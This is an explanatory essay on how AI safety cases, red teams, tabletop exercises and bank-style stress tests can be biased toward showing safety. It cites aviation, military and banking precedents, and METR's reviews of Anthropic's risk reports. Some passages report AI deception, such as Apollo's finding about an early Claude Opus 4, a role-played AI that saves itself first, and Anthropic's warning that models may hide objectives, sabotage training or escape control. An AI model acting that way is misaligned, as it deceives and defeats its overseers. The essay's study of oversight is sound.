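A developer writing a safety case first chooses which threats to consider, and it needs no evidence about any threat it leaves out. It then chooses the tasks used to test the model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) warns that confirmation bias could lead developers to pick tasks that are unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability. The paper's checklist gives the example of a team that notices its task is unusually hard and replaces it with an easier one.

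Convenience also affects the choice of tasks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that question-and-answer benchmarks that a computer can grade made up about 40 percent of the biological risk tests in Anthropic's model cards, 50 percent in OpenAI's and 80 percent in Google DeepMind's. Convenient tests don't always help the developer, as Anthropic found when its models began passing most of them.

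Testers also decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. They may have a few weeks before launch, while an attacker may spend months adapting the model with data the testers never saw.

Finally, someone has to decide when to stop looking for doubts without knowing how many remain. A team will probably recheck a test that the model unexpectedly failed, in case of a mistake, and accept a pass that it expected. Both decisions are reasonable and can be made honestly, but together they remove errors that make the model look dangerous and keep those that make it look safe.

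### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. The crew could not reach the fire, and all 14 people on board died. Eighteen months earlier, the aircraft's manufacturer had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But that record came partly from younger aircraft doing less demanding work. By 2006 the Nimrods were ageing and the RAF was using them heavily.

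The risk of fuel reaching the hot pipes came from design decisions dating back to the 1960s, and the fleet had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s. The fire started in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturer had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to an extract from Haddon-Cave's review that Parallel Project Training published as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fatal hazard was among the unresolved ones. The customer still accepted the work as complete, at a meeting that *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes as a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers who maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed.

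Haddon-Cave listed poor design, budget cuts, reorganisation and the difficulty of maintaining old aircraft among the causes, along with wishful thinking. But he concluded that a careful safety case would have saved XV230, and he found the same fault in military safety cases generally. The people who wrote them set out to argue that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

He recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "Risk Cases", to remind people that they were managing risk and not assuming safety. He wanted short, readable documents that front-line crews and engineers helped to write. The Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases, but the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation still gives its inspectors a list of the Nimrod shortcomings he criticised.

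Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write these documents instead of paying industry to do it. That would have given the job to people who knew the aircraft and had no product to defend. An AI developer that writes its own safety case knows the system but has a product to defend.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks the problem lies in the safety case format itself. She questioned the use of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her reasons in a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers. She wrote that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers who start from the finished argument are prone to the same bias.

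Leveson also doubts that regulators can evaluate whatever argument a company chooses to make. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. She prefers rules that are based on past accidents and tell companies what they must do, as in civil aviation, which has an excellent safety record. In a second message, she argued that a company following a required process cannot choose which evidence to show.

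Peter Wilkinson, who regulated British offshore oil after Piper Alpha, defends safety cases in a review of Leveson's *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, and says this is why British and Australian regulators put so much effort into challenging safety cases. He considers the Nimrod a bad example of the method. He also cites a 2003 literature review which found that, for some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. However, Wilkinson helped to build the system he defends, and the literature review dealt largely with people's perceptions. He and Leveson agree that few rigorous studies have tested whether safety cases prevent accidents.

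Leveson's alternative, rules based on past accidents, is hard to apply to AI because it requires a long history of similar systems. Wilkinson's remedy depends on a regulator with enough skilled staff to find the errors. An AI developer that chooses its own reviewer gets a weaker version of this remedy.

Hawkins also accepts Leveson's criticism but thinks a better process can answer it. In his method, authors look for reasons why each level of the argument might be wrong before they write the next. Independent reviewers then examine the result. His example is an insulin pump with three listed hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. An author would have to ask whether the list was complete before arguing that the pump controls each hazard. Hawkins doesn't test whether the method reduces bias.

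### Outside challengers

Barrett and colleagues say outright that writing a safety case is an example of motivated reasoning. A developer may be trying to demonstrate that its system is safe, not to find out whether it is. Apart from confirmation bias, they list five biases that could affect the result:

- **Overconfidence:** trusting test methods more than their record justifies.
- **Anchoring:** giving early results too much weight.
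- **Availability:** considering only the threats that come easily to mind.
- **Groupthink:** leaving a shared view unchallenged.
- **Authority:** believing well-known experts over less famous ones with better arguments.

Barrett and colleagues propose that developers argue as strongly as they can for safety while other people try to defeat the argument. The team that wrote the argument first attacks it, using premortems and other methods, then colleagues from outside the team do, and then third parties. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution largely cancel out. They mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. A participant attributed the finding partly to the fact that the reviewers had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

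The biases will cancel out only if the two sides are about equally strong. A prosecutor can compel witnesses to testify, but an outside reviewer of an AI model normally sees only what the developer chooses to share. A developer can also appoint an internal devil's advocate, but that person is a poor substitute for someone who sincerely disagrees.

### The arithmetic of confidence

Barrett and colleagues then ask how confident a developer must be in each part of the argument to be confident in the whole. Their example is the small part of the hacking template about switching a model off within seven days. This part has seven components, all of which must hold, so if they are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. With illustrative figures, including 60, 80 and 90 percent for the three claims that rest directly on evidence, the result is about 20 percent.

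With seven components, the developer needs about 99.3 percent confidence in each to be 95 percent confident in the whole, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A full safety case has many more components. With 50, the developer would need about 99.9 percent confidence in each.

Barrett and colleagues also use a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7 percent come to about 5 percent, nearly the same answer. They write that both methods assume independence, but the cautious one is valid without that assumption. The chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the failures are related.

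Confidence would be much higher if each component had two independent arguments, either of which was enough to support it. A component would then fail only if both arguments failed, so two arguments that each had a 10 percent chance of failing would leave 1 percent doubt. The table shows the confidence in all seven components together.

| Confidence in each argument | One argument per component | Two independent arguments per component |
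|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 75% |
| 90% | 48% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% | 98% |
| 99.3% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

With two arguments per component, each argument needs only about 91.5 percent confidence for the overall confidence to reach 95 percent. With three, each needs about 81 percent.

These gains depend on the arguments failing for unrelated reasons. If there is a 5 percent chance that both arguments for a component rest on the same mistake, confidence in that component can't exceed 95 percent. With seven such components, each with its own possible mistake, confidence in the whole case falls back to 70 percent at most. Two arguments could easily share a mistake if they come from one team that used the same tests and hoped for the same answer for both. An argument from an outside group that ran its own tests would add more confidence.

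A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is poor, so low confidence in a safety case does not necessarily mean a high chance of disaster. But a developer that claims 95 percent confidence should be able to explain how it became so sure of each part of the case.

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify the doubts by prompting 50 copies of a small OpenAI model for estimates. The results were a 66 percent chance that evaluators might bias their tasks under pressure and a 67 percent chance that developers would have reasons not to shut a model down. The estimates were consistent across runs, but that is weak evidence that they were right, since copies of one model tend to make the same errors.

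### What AI safety cases leave out

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares published proposals for AI safety cases with long-standing practice in industries such as aviation. It mainly criticises the AI proposals for starting too late. Engineers in other industries begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. They consider an aircraft engine safe because of many decisions made during its development, including but not limited to testing. The AI proposals mostly concern a finished model, which is considered safe because its developer looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find enough to judge it unsafe.

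Hawkins points out that starting a safety case late also makes bias more likely. By then the developer has spent the money and announced the product, so it is easier to change the argument than the product.

Feakins and colleagues want developers to start with hazards, or anything that could cause harm. The developer would try to remove each hazard, reduce the risk from those it could not remove, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. For example, it might change the training data to reduce a model's knowledge of biological weapons, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and record the risk that remains. A hazard log lists ways the company's own product could do harm, so keeping one from the start would make the company routinely write at least brief scenarios of its own failure.

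They also find a flaw in the hacking template, which gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack but doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient. They question proposals that count only harms above billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, because the same fault in a model can cause both small and large harms.

Feakins and colleagues mainly assess published research, so developers may do more of this work internally than the paper suggests. They also accept that the AI researchers test models rigorously and do not intend to produce rubber stamps.

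### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases, and outsiders have reviewed some of them. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic treated full automation of AI research as an early sign of danger in other fields, and it reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not do this because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had already passed most of the tests meant to settle this question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

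METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. According to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer staff could give to the survey's most important question was "unlikely", which covered anything below 50 percent. Anthropic told staff that it would use their answers to decide whether a higher safety level applied, and it described the abilities in the key table as ones "that we don't expect to see".

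Five of the 16 people at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that a model could speed up AI research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

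Nearly all these faults made the model look safer, which is what wishful thinking would produce. But METR was checking for overstated safety, so it was less likely to notice errors in the other direction. METR also had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. Even without pressure, following up only the worrying answers is misleading. If two of the other eleven had misread the question and given overly reassuring answers, nobody would have found out.

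METR recommended letting staff answer with any percentage. The card experiments support this, since people's wishes affected the probabilities they stated less than the predictions they made.

METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Much of this evidence appeared after Anthropic released the model, and METR published its review in May, too late to affect the release decision. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and clarify that staff had considered only "modest" improvements to the model's tools. Neither correction would change the report's conclusion.

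An earlier review led to more substantial changes. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes Anthropic as saying that METR's questions about its 2025 pilot report had revealed a gap and helped speed up changes in its practices. The public version of that report (Anthropic, 2025) omitted passages that could help people misuse AI or that revealed commercial secrets. METR (2025) saw the full text and judged the redactions justified on balance. For a later report with five redacted passages, METR (2026) considered the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's reasons, the public's interest in the information and whether the missing text mattered.

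The February section on automated research had no such redactions for METR to assess, but readers still could not see the survey questions or the results of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review, but it removed nothing. It let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive information.

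Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, shows that a developer can also make a safety claim easier to support by changing the risk threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may be more precise, but a developer that changes its definition of unacceptable risk should also report how its models measure against the old one.

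In the same report, Anthropic downgraded one of its February conclusions after contractors' chats had run for eleven months without the filters against biological weapons. It also redacted one incident. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, could have requested an outside review but did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it should next time. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* makes a similar complaint that, for a later model, Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence about chemical and biological risks and disclosed no independent check.

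A reviewer who read only the argument could not have discovered that the filters were off. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier British inquiry that safety auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was actually happening. To find a gap like Anthropic's, a reviewer would need permission to inspect the running system.

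## Red teams and tabletop exercises

An outsider who inspects a developer's running system does part of a red team's job. Armies and computer security firms used red teams long before AI developers did. A red team mostly finds flaws in whatever its employer tells it to attack, and AI developers usually tell theirs to attack the model.

### The model, the argument and the strategy

Suppose a developer wants to release a model with a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. One red team could attack the model by trying to get dangerous instructions past the filter. Another could attack the safety case, for example by asking whether the testers were as skilled and patient as a real terrorist. Even if the filter works and the safety case is sound, building such models could be a mistake if other companies will copy the abilities within a year and leave out the filter, so a third team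 could attack the company's strategy by asking whether it should build them at all.

Developers report attacks on their models in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. In the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived people so readily. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 covers red teaming on violent attacks, biological weapons and prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a model.

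Attacks on the argument are rarer and mostly appear outside system cards. The best examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and an internal Anthropic team also reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report. Neither of the two system cards attacks the company's strategy, which is unsurprising because a developer writes a system card to accompany a model it has decided to release. The leading developers do not seem to publish such attacks anywhere else either. The closest is Barak's premortem, which he wrote in a personal capacity.

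In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues surveyed what developers and researchers called red teaming. The purpose was often vague, and the exercises differed widely in who took part, what resources they had and what decisions the results informed. Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might be doing useful work in private, but thought that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verged on "security theater".

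That criticism now applies less to tests for dangerous abilities. Developers tie some of these tests to thresholds they have named in advance, and in August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra after it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. That test had a defined scope and a real consequence. The criticism still applies fully to tests of strategy, for which developers have announced neither a scope nor a consequence.

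### How a tabletop exercise runs

Testers can question a model thousands of times, but a strategy's success also depends on what rivals, governments and the company's own board do. In a tabletop exercise, people act out those decisions. The organisers write the starting conditions and assign roles, the players choose their actions in rounds, and a facilitator decides what happens as a result.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler describes an exercise based on *AI 2027* with about a dozen players. One played the American president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. If it had to choose, his AI would save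 itself before doing what was right for people, though it wasn't evil.

Organisers can change almost every part of the exercise. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how an animal welfare group ran it once unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote its own scenario. Players from farming, government, AI companies and the media negotiated in four rounds over three hours.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a more formal exercise about an AI crisis. In RAND's format, participants play senior members of the US National Security Council. Guided by a simulated national security advisor, they discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend one to the president. The organisers designed the exercise to improve the government's response, so participants will learn little about whether a developer's plan before the crisis was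 sound.

In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator decides whether each move works. If the Chinese team tries to steal an American model, the facilitator can make a judgement, roll dice or consult a set of rules. Facilitators improvise many of these rulings, and one player of the AI Futures Project's exercise was frustrated that creative strategies depended on the facilitator's quick decisions.

In the debrief, the players reveal what they were trying to do and discuss what went wrong. A player who lost may not know why until an opponent explains it.

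### What recurs when people play out AI races

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported on 43 games held over four years, drawing on the facilitators' experience. Races between the teams were destabilising. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Computer security was critical, and unexpected crises could change a game dramatically.

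These patterns are relevant to any developer whose plan depends on a stable lead or a lasting agreement, but they come from what facilitators noticed and remembered. The designers also built the game to explore races, so it is not surprising that players raced.

The AI Futures Project held about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027*. Outsiders know of the results mostly from scattered accounts by players and organisers. One player thought the Chinese side could have been bolder and wanted to try again. When a reader suggested plausible moves that nobody had made in any exercise, one of the organisers conceded that the players might have lacked imagination.

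That concession is one reason not to treat role-play results as forecasts. Another is that the designers set many of the odds. If they give the AI dangerous values on four of a die's six faces, about two-thirds of games will start with a dangerous AI, however safe real systems are. The players also know less than the people they represent and have much less to lose.

An exercise can still expose a gap in a plan. If a team follows a developer's plan exactly and loses control of its model after a series of believable moves, the developer learns that the plan can fail that way, even though it doesn't know how likely that series is.

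Very little is publicly known about the exercises that developers run on themselves. When OpenAI introduced its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, it promised regular safety drills to test itself against "the pressures of our business and our own culture". In October 2024, Anthropic promised to rehearse several kinds of incident, including having to pause training. Neither company seems to have published any results, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's managers rehearsed a pause before the company dropped its promise to pause.

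### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the US military held a war game called Millennium Challenge, which involved more than 13,500 people and cost about $250 million. Joint Forces Command ran it to assess "rapid decisive operations", its new concept for fighting wars. Blue, the American side, faced Red, a fictional country on the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red's forces.

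Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid Blue's electronic surveillance. He struck first with a mass of cruise missiles and, by the usual account, sank 16 ships. The organisers suspended the game and brought most of the fleet back. According to Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, they ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships, after working backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

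Other rulings helped Blue. Red could not begin significant attacks at night, and a later version of the rules let Blue's land forces, but not Red's, start night battles. Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have owned even if the manufacturer had delivered them a year early. From 29 July, the exercise director sent instructions for Red's forces to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to Van Riper. For the rest of the game, the director and the senior adviser to Blue set the main battlefield conditions.

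The organisers had practical reasons for much of this. They did not have enough staff to run the game around the clock, and the simulated battle had to match the schedule of real troops who were carrying out operations. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that a force killed on the first day would sit idle for the next 13, whereas reviving it gave the military 13 more days of experiments.

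Red had also benefited from faults in the simulation, one of which stopped Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when a naval expert removed every hit by such a missile, only one more ship survived.

Van Riper was an unhappy participant and not a neutral witness, but he rated the effect of each restriction separately and judged several minor. Joint Forces Command admitted that it had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted". Its spokesman still maintained that the game had validated the main concepts, and the *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the "most extensive and realistic assessment" of them so far.

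Restarting the game was reasonable, since thousands of people were there to train, but it was a mistake to discard the first result and then treat the second game as a test of the strategy. A developer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Its team might lose control of an imaginary model, decide that the real safety staff would have noticed the problem, run the exercise again, and report only the better outcome.

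### Writing the plan out as a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends a method that one person can use alone. The person proposing a plan writes a concrete story in which people carry it out and it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every important actor is acting in its own best interests. If the writer can't produce a plausible story, the plan probably has a serious flaw.

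In an early draft by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but much of the technology they would need to check each other's compliance did not exist yet. The group noticed this and added a crash programme to develop the technology. It also quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks of plans to beat China to AGI, "Then what?" Many people who want to win the race have not said what they would do with a one-year lead.

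The same question applies to the plan CA23 attributed to Anthropic, which is to take the lead in AI, then pause and use the lead to work on safety. In the short invented story below, a developer tries this plan.

| Date in the story | What the plan needs | Who has a reason to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival pauses for five months of safety work | Investors, who paid for the lead |
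| March | The rival carries on at its old pace | The rival, whose own models can now speed up its research |
| May | The main safety method fails, and managers extend the pause by three months | The managers, who would lose the lead |
| September | The developer resumes, still in first place | The rival, which has no reason to wait |

The plan is in trouble by March. The rival needs to do six months of work to catch up, and if it works more than 20 percent faster than before, it will finish within the five-month pause. After the pause is extended in May, the rival no longer needs to speed up. It catches up in July, and in September the developer has to start on a more dangerous model with no lead left.

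This story shows what the plan is missing, though it doesn't prove that the plan is bad. The developer could seek an agreement with its rival, prepare a fallback in case the safety work overruns, or decide in January what it will do in May if the method fails. It could also conclude that a six-month lead is too short for the plan.

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls that scenario "unrealistically smooth" because it leaves out strange events that are individually unlikely, though some will almost certainly happen. Such events can delay AI more than they can speed it up, so MIRI put the median date at around 2030 or 2031, even though the most likely single story ended in 2027.

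People who plan around one scenario are also more likely to stick to their first estimate of a risk, according to Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020). The AI Futures Project acknowledges these dangers and adds that scenario writers can grow more confident while skipping the parts they don't understand. It recommends writing several scenarios and showing them to outside reviewers.

One reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim instead of their interests. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan may depend on irrational behaviour if its author can justify expecting it. That is sensible, but a motivated developer could always find reasons to expect its rivals to be unusually patient.

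The method's proponents have preferred outcomes too. They introduced it while preparing a scenario to support their advice to the US government. In the scenario they later published, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that the project assumes in its projections that AI will continue to be built the way it is today.

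The group also tests other people's proposals against its own picture of the future. It sees little use for legal liability in a scenario where an American developer is two months ahead of a Chinese one and unsure whether it can trust its best model. The group accepts that someone who worries mainly about criminals using AI would test liability against a different scenario and might well approve of it.

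Another weakness of the method is that it starts by asking for a story in which the plan works, so a developer could write a plausible one and still have no scenario in which its own strategy fails. Failure comes up only in the "what if" questions that the AI Futures Project suggests asking next. These include what happens if safety is much harder than expected and what happens if the chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, though few chief executives will raise the second question themselves.

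### Four design choices

Organisers can rule out the company's failure through their choice of scenario. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, leaves out new British government policies so that officials can test policies against all five of its futures. A developer could likewise leave its own plan out of some scenarios, but it also needs one that begins with the plan in full operation. Someone who sincerely doubts the plan should write that scenario, because appointed devil's advocates have been less effective than sincere dissenters in experiments.

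The choice of referee is just as important. In Millennium Challenge, an adviser to one side helped decide the outcome for both. A developer needs a referee who gains nothing if the developer's strategy succeeds in the exercise, and who writes down the reason for each ruling. The referee could still restart the game to make good use of the players' time, as long as the first result stays on the record.

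An exercise's results are useful only if they reach the people who make the decision. In 1999, US Central Command held a war game called Desert Crossing about removing Saddam Hussein from power. As the 2003 invasion of Iraq approached, General Anthony Zinni, who had led the game, called the command and told the staff to revisit it. By his account, they had never heard of it. An AI developer can avoid losing results this way by having the exercise's referee report directly to the board and to an outside body that keeps a copy of the report.

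Another general, Victor Renuart, remembered Desert Crossing differently. He said the planners had considered its conclusions but rejected them because they called for a much larger invasion force than the planners wanted. If he was right, the planners knew the conclusions but were not obliged to act on them. A developer should therefore decide before the game what each result will require. For example, if the referee rules that the company would lose its lead before finishing its safety work, the board could be required to fund a fallback or delay the next model within 60 days.

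## Outside rules and bodies that make a company examine its own failure

A board that promises to act on a bad result can change its mind when one arrives. Large banks have less freedom because a supervisor chooses the disaster they must plan for and can limit their dividends if they have too little capital to survive it. AI developers face a looser mix of rules on selling shares, AI laws, outside testers and employee protections. These arrangements differ in who chooses the failure to examine, who judges the company's response, and what happens if that response is inadequate. They also differ in whether anyone has shown that they work, and the evidence is best for banks.

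### When banks measure their own risk

Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is their owners' money, to absorb losses on loans. Riskier loans require more capital. Under international rules known as Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, large banks could calculate the required amount from their own estimate of how likely each borrower was to default within a year. For a typical company loan of €100 million, lowering that estimate from 2 percent to 1 percent reduces the required capital from about €9.2 million to €7.4 million.

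Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loan records for *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Banks moved to the new rules one portfolio at a time, so the researchers could compare loans within the same bank. The banks' estimates for regulators were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Loans under the new rules needed less capital than the others but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so somebody there apparently knew about the risk, and the low estimates look more like strategic misrepresentation than wishful thinking.

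*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), by Matthew Plosser and João Santos, compared banks' risk estimates for American loans that several banks had made jointly to the same borrower. Banks short of capital gave lower estimates than better-funded banks did. Across a portfolio, the difference could reach one percentage point, which could raise a typical bank's main capital ratio by up to a third. The bias was greater for large, risky and opaque loans. Laboratory participants also leaned further towards the conclusions they wanted when the evidence was ambiguous.

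Outsiders could copy this design for AI by asking several developers to estimate the danger from one another's models as well as their own, with equal access to each. If every company rated its own model safer than its rivals did, differences between the models would not easily explain the pattern.

### When the supervisor chooses the disaster

In a stress test, the supervisor tells banks which bad future to consider. The American version works roughly as follows:

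1. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) writes a severe recession. In 2025, unemployment rose to 10 percent, house prices fell by 33 percent and commercial property fell by 30 percent.
2. Banks send the Fed detailed data on their loans, investments and income.
3. The Fed uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses and income over nine quarters.
4. It takes the largest fall in the bank's capital ratio, adds a year of planned dividends and turns the total into a required buffer.
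5. If a bank's actual capital later dips into the buffer, limits on its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses apply automatically.

If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12 to 8.5 percent in the test and its dividends come to 0.5 percent, it must hold a buffer of 4 percent (the 3.5-point fall plus the dividends) on top of the basic 4.5 percent. The bank doesn't choose the recession or the model, so hopeful assumptions by its managers have little effect on the result.

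For several years, the Fed could also reject a bank's plans because the bank had analysed its risks badly. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan to pay shareholders more, although the bank had passed the numerical test, partly because Citigroup could not properly project losses in parts of its global business. AI regulators could use a similar power against a developer whose system tests well but who cannot explain how its safety plan might fail.

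The first American stress test, in 2009, covered 19 banks and found that 10 of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino found in *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014) that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but learned from the test how large the gaps were. Confidence in the banks recovered afterwards, though not only because of the test. The government had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise its own.

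Supervisors can also leave the failure of their own strategy out of a test. In July 2010, European supervisors passed Ireland's two largest banks in a stress test, and by November Ireland needed an international rescue. The supervisors had counted losses on government bonds only when banks held them for trading, and banks held most of theirs for other purposes. This amounted to assuming that European governments would succeed in their effort to prevent any of them from defaulting, but Greece imposed losses on its bondholders in 2012.

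Stress tests can also become outdated. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, published its stress test and then left the model unchanged for years. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen concluded in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that the model's estimates were out of date and that the fall in house prices it assumed was too mild. The government had to take over both companies in 2008.

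Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and its depositors fled. The main scenarios in the Fed's recent stress tests had featured falling rates, and the bank was not due to take its first test until 2024. The Fed found in its review of the collapse that when the bank's own interest-rate model produced worrying results, managers changed the model's assumptions.

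Banks can prepare for a test they can predict, but fairness seems to require publishing the details. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment before using them. AI developers would be even more tempted to prepare, since they could train a model to pass a known test.

### Starting from the failure

A reverse stress test starts by assuming that the bank has failed. British regulators have required one since 2010, partly because few banks had imagined what happened in 2008. A firm must identify events that would make its business plan unworkable and judge how likely they are. If the risk of failure is higher than the firm is willing to bear, it must act to prevent or reduce that risk. The firm's board or senior managers must approve the exercise.

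Regulators set the point of failure earlier than bankruptcy. A bank can fail while it still has capital if customers and other banks stop dealing with it, so its planners have to consider panic as well as losses. They might imagine a week in which customers withdraw a third of the bank's deposits, trace it back to a rumour about bad property loans, and discover that most of the bank's large depositors belong to one industry and talk to each other. The bank could then seek other depositors or hold more cash.

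Reverse stress testing is the closest any industry comes to requiring companies to imagine their own failure. But the company chooses the scenario, and it can pick one so extreme that no precaution would help, such as a nuclear war. The regulator therefore has to judge whether the choice was useful. Banks rarely publish the results, and no well-known study has tested whether reverse stress tests prevent failures, so the case for them rests mainly on their logic.

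An AI regulator could copy the reverse stress test more easily than the ordinary one. The Fed can calculate a bank's capital in a recession because it has long records of how loans perform. Nobody has comparable records for calculating whether a developer would keep control of its models during a period of very fast progress. A developer could still assume that one of its models was operating outside its control even though staff had followed every safety rule, and look for the shortest plausible series of events that could have led to this. The regulator could then see that such a series of events was possible and that the company had not prevented it, without knowing how likely it was.

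### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it amended the filing three times in November. American law requires a company making such a filing to describe the main things that could make the investment fail. If the prospectus is materially false or leaves out something important, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable. A legal safe harbour protects forecasts by companies that are already listed if the forecasts carry proper warnings, but it does not cover initial offerings.

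A prospectus is one of the few places where an AI developer faces a serious penalty for misleading people about its future. If developers' public scenarios are hopeful because of strategic misrepresentation, their prospectuses should be less hopeful.

Anthropic's IPO filing contained 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. In another passage, quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had a growing role in its research, including safety research. It warned that misaligned models could undermine that work, plant weaknesses in the training of later models or operate outside the company's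 control. Anthropic added that its models were getting better at hiding their objectives, so it might become less able to measure how safe they are.

In each of these brief own-failure scenarios, Anthropic uses powerful models to build and study better ones, as it plans to, and the result is bad. Neither future in the company's 2028 paper included such a scenario. Chakravorti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic also acknowledged human oversight can fail under pressure to improve productivity. This acknowledgement places a cause of failure inside an organisation, which developers' public scenarios hardly ever do.

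The contrast is still weak evidence that Anthropic misrepresented its beliefs elsewhere. A company can be sued for omitting a danger from its prospectus but is rarely sued for overstating one, so its lawyers have a strong reason to add warnings. Amodei had also described several of the same dangers in his January essay, where omitting them carried no such penalty. The documents' different audiences explain the contrast at least as well as misrepresentation does.

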